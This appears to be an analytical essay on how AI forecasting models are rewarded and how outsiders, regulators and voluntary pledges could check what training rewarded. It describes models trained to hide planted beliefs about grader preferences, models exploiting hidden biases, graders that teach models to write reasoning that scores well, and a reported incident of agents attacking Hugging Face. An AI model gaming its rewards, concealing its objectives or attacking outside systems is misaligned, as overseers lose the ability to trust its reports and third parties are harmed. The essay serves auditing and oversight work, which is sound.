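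Another developer used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a small reasoning model, o4-mini, on 979 examples from 344 forecasting questions. The reward was 60% accuracy and 40% a grade for reasoning, which the developer hoped would stop the model from memorising results. The trained system averaged 3.23 points on 35 tournament questions, against 4.16 for a simpler system built on the untrained model. It did better on the nine numeric questions and worse on the 26 yes-or-no ones. The samples are too small and the systems too different to show what the reasoning grade contributed.

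An added reward does no harm if the model can earn it whatever probability it states. Ye and colleagues rely on this when they argue that their formatting checks leave the best forecast unchanged. A grader that reads an argument may instead prefer a confident conclusion. Suppose the accuracy part is the negative Brier score, and the grade rises by 0.3 as the forecast q goes from 0 to 1. For a model that believes p, the part of the reward that depends on q is

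−0.6 (q − p)² + 0.4 × 0.3q,

which is highest at q = p + 0.10. Apart from forecasts already close to 1, every forecast would come out ten percentage points too high. The objection that Bengio and colleagues raise to human ratings seems to apply to automated graders too.

Market prices are a steadier target than single results. When the true chance is 0.30, a yes-or-no result has a variance of 0.21, while a price that is typically off by 0.05 has a mean squared error of 0.0025. Xu and colleagues describe training on prices as trading variance for bias. The bias arises because a model trained to minimize its squared distance from the price does best by reporting the price it expects. If traders pay 0.08 for long shots worth 0.05, the model learns to forecast 0.08.

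The developer of the archived internet first scored the model against Polymarket prices, then switched to actual outcomes because what the model learned from prices carried over poorly to other questions. The developer guesses that heavily traded questions attract a lot of published commentary, so the model learned to look up other people's forecasts. Scoring against old prices preserves consequence invariance, because those prices can't react to the model. Scoring against current prices might not, if traders follow the model's forecasts and move the prices that determine its score.

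### After the main training run

In *Trading-R1* (2025), a language model chooses among five trading signals from −2 to 2, and its reward depends on how far the asset then beats or trails the market. The formula subtracts a cost for trading and penalises calls in the wrong direction more heavily. Anyone who reads it can see that it rewards profit. But if a developer trained twenty versions of a model on the Brier score and released the most profitable one, readers could not tell from the reward formula that the developer had selected for profit.

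Choosing the most profitable of twenty versions of a model once has a limited effect, because the choice carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. A company that did this every month for two years, building each generation on the last winner, could add up to about 104 bits, enough in principle to single out one possibility among 10³¹. Noise in the profits would waste much of this capacity, but the rest would push the model towards whatever makes money.

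Training on people's ratings, the usual last stage for a chat assistant, can undo a model's calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions before its final stage of training and less so afterwards. A company that put its forecaster through the same stage could truthfully say that the model had learned to forecast from a proper score alone, even if its calibration had since worsened. The company could avoid this loss by keeping the forecaster fixed and having a separate assistant present its numbers, as long as the assistant could not change them.

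Retraining on data from after release is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues forbid a training run to use the consequences of its own predictor's forecasts, but they let a later run include them as ordinary records in a larger dataset. If a published forecast of 0.99 set off a bank run, the next predictor would learn from the record that the forecast appeared and that the bank then failed. This should make it better at predicting bank runs, but training would not reward it for its predecessor's success.

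FutureWorld, by contrast, rewards the model each day for its own forecasts from the day before. It saved a version of the model after each of eight days of training and compared them all on the same 500 questions. Calling each day a separate run would not make the process consequence-invariant, because the model would still earn rewards for its own live forecasts. An outsider classifying a company's retraining should therefore focus on whose forecasts earn the reward, which matters much more than how often the company retrains.

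### What an outsider could inspect

The reward code is the easiest part to check, but knowing the name of the score is not enough. Ye and colleagues point out that the log score stops being exactly proper once a program puts a floor under the probabilities, so a company could in good faith wrongly describe its reward as strictly proper. Programmers add a floor because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Suppose the program raises any probability below 0.01 to 0.01 when it scores the actual result. A forecaster that believes an event has a 0.02 chance then expects a score of −0.098 if it reports 0.02 and a better score of −0.092 if it reports zero. With this floor, zero is the best report for any belief below about 0.027.

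The published code may also differ from the code that ran. An auditor with the training logs could recalculate the rewards from the recorded forecasts and results. If the rewards for 1% of the attempts included an extra term for profit, a random sample of 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. This check depends on the logs being accurate. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommended keeping records of its agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The same practice would suit a forecaster's training logs.

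An auditor should also read the training questions and check when each one resolved and who or what decided the answer. Questions about customers' own decisions need the closest review, because a customer may have read a forecast before the question resolved. For forecasters that search, Xu and colleagues want training reports to list which of the model's actions receive credit. The company should also name the proper score it uses. Turtel and colleagues found that five such scores produced forecasters with different strengths, so a developer can favour some customers over others through its choice of score and still call its reward strictly proper.

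How the company chose which version to release is the hardest thing to verify. An auditor could ask for every saved version with its score on a fixed test, and question the company if it released the seventh best. But the top scores will often differ by less than the margin of error, and then the company can release the version customers liked most and justify the choice by its Brier score. Naming a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as releasing the latest version, would prevent this.

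An outsider can test a model without the company's help by checking whether its stated probability changes when only the stakes change, as Yamin and colleagues did with small models. Their method also works on commercial systems whose random variation users cannot switch off. Failing this test would not prove that the company had rewarded usefulness, since ordinary small models failed too.

Passing the test also proves little, because a forecaster that understates the probability of all bad news by 0.05 gives the same number whatever the stakes. To catch it, an outsider would have to collect its forecasts of unwelcome events and compare the average with how often those events happened. With forecasts about as uncertain as those in the earlier example of customer renewals, a bias of 0.05 would reach twice its standard error after about 260 independent questions. That is a quarter of the number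 the company would need to see the same bias in its Brier score, but collecting that many outcomes could still take years for long-range forecasts.

An auditor with access to the model itself can look for traces of what training rewarded. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a trained model and a reference model give to each possible next word, and lists the words that training made more likely. One test used a model that had been taught 52 false beliefs about what automated graders prefer and then trained to hide them. The list included "chocolate", which pointed to a planted belief that recipes score better when they contain chocolate.

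*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second mode of the model to review its answers using the same internal states. On a test model with hidden biases, the second mode detected when the model was exploiting them and named the particular bias. The model detected none of this when simply asked to review itself. Both methods succeeded on biases about recognisable subjects, but they may not detect a shift of 0.05 in a forecaster's probabilities.

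*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a range of objectives that could explain a model's behaviour and narrows it with further rounds of evidence. For forecasters, some of that ambiguity will always remain, because if training succeeded completely, a model trained on the Brier score and one trained on the Brier score plus an optimal user's payoff would give identical forecasts.

Because behaviour reveals so little, Bengio and colleagues would rather build consequence invariance into the training objective. One objective they sketch has a part that fits the model's beliefs to the record of the past and a part that extends those beliefs to the future. A block in the code stops errors about the future from altering beliefs about the past. An auditor could look for that block, but Bengio and colleagues have not shown that it satisfies their mathematical definition.

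Four independent assessors are about to get this kind of access. Under agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026, they may see saved versions of models, source code and training data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

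Apollo has to judge whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, which is difficult. A forecasting start-up should be much easier to audit. It may have one reward formula and a few thousand training questions, and there is a definite answer to whether the reward depended on anything besides the forecast and the result.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring disclosure of the reward. Its Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document, among other things, what they designed the model to optimise for. Breaking a promise on its website might only embarrass a provider, but adding a profit term and leaving it out of this document would break the law.

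However, the public does not see the document. Providers give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information, listed in the AI Act's *Annex XII*. That list does not include the training objective, so a customer could not learn from either source what a forecaster's developer had rewarded.

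The duty probably does not apply to small forecasting firms. The Act covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A system that returns only probabilities fits that description poorly, although the language model inside it may fit well. Most published forecasters start from somebody else's language model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Forecasting training that costs a few thousand dollars uses far less.

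The maker of the original model cannot document what a forecasting firm rewarded later, because it has no way of knowing. It may not have to document its own objective either. According to the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), the relevant part of Annex XI applies to all providers of these models, subject to Article 53(2). That article exempts models released under a free and open licence, unless they pose systemic risk. So if a small firm trains an open model to forecast, probably nobody has to write down the reward.

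A large AI company that teaches its own assistant to forecast would be covered, but its document would describe a system with many rewards, and forecast accuracy might be a minor one. Customers of small firms could get firmer protection from a contract that specifies the score and lets them send an auditor.

### How voluntary limits have fared

Without a law or a contract, an accuracy-only commitment is voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the safety policy for its own development and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

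The episode suggests that a company will reconsider a costly limit when its rivals don't share it. Accuracy-only training costs much less than a pause, since the company can keep releasing models, but rivals that train on users' ratings could still take its customers. Anthropic changed its policy in public, but a forecasting firm could change its reward without any customer noticing. A pledge about rewards is therefore worth little unless the firm also commits to announcing changes before they take effect.

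OpenAI's September guidelines are closer to an accuracy-only pledge, because they limit what a training signal may depend on. They recommend against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model may then learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for spotting bad behaviour. The 40% reasoning grade described above would conflict with this advice if the grader read the model's step-by-step reasoning.

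The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies use or release a model. A forecasting pledge with the same scope would allow a company to choose between model versions based on profit. OpenAI also presented the guidelines as practices it expects to change, and called safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) an "aspirational north star".

Companies have broken this limit by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes an automated scan at OpenAI which found that graders had read models' reasoning in some earlier training runs, and it mentions a similar lapse at Anthropic. A forecasting firm could make the same sort of mistake by leaving on a helpfulness grader from another project. Even if the firm was sincere about its pledge, it could need routine scans of its logs to catch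 the mistake.

Some voluntary limits have held, at least for a time. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also argues for training its most advanced models without live internet access. That rule would suit forecasters too, and AlphaBet's training already followed it.

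OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. A forecaster's small errors would not cause a public incident like that.

Companies can also deliver less than they pledged. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of this promise, because assessors get only the access that OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs. A forecasting company could avoid this problem by specifying in its pledge what the auditor can access, including the full training logs, every saved version of the model and the written rule for choosing among them.
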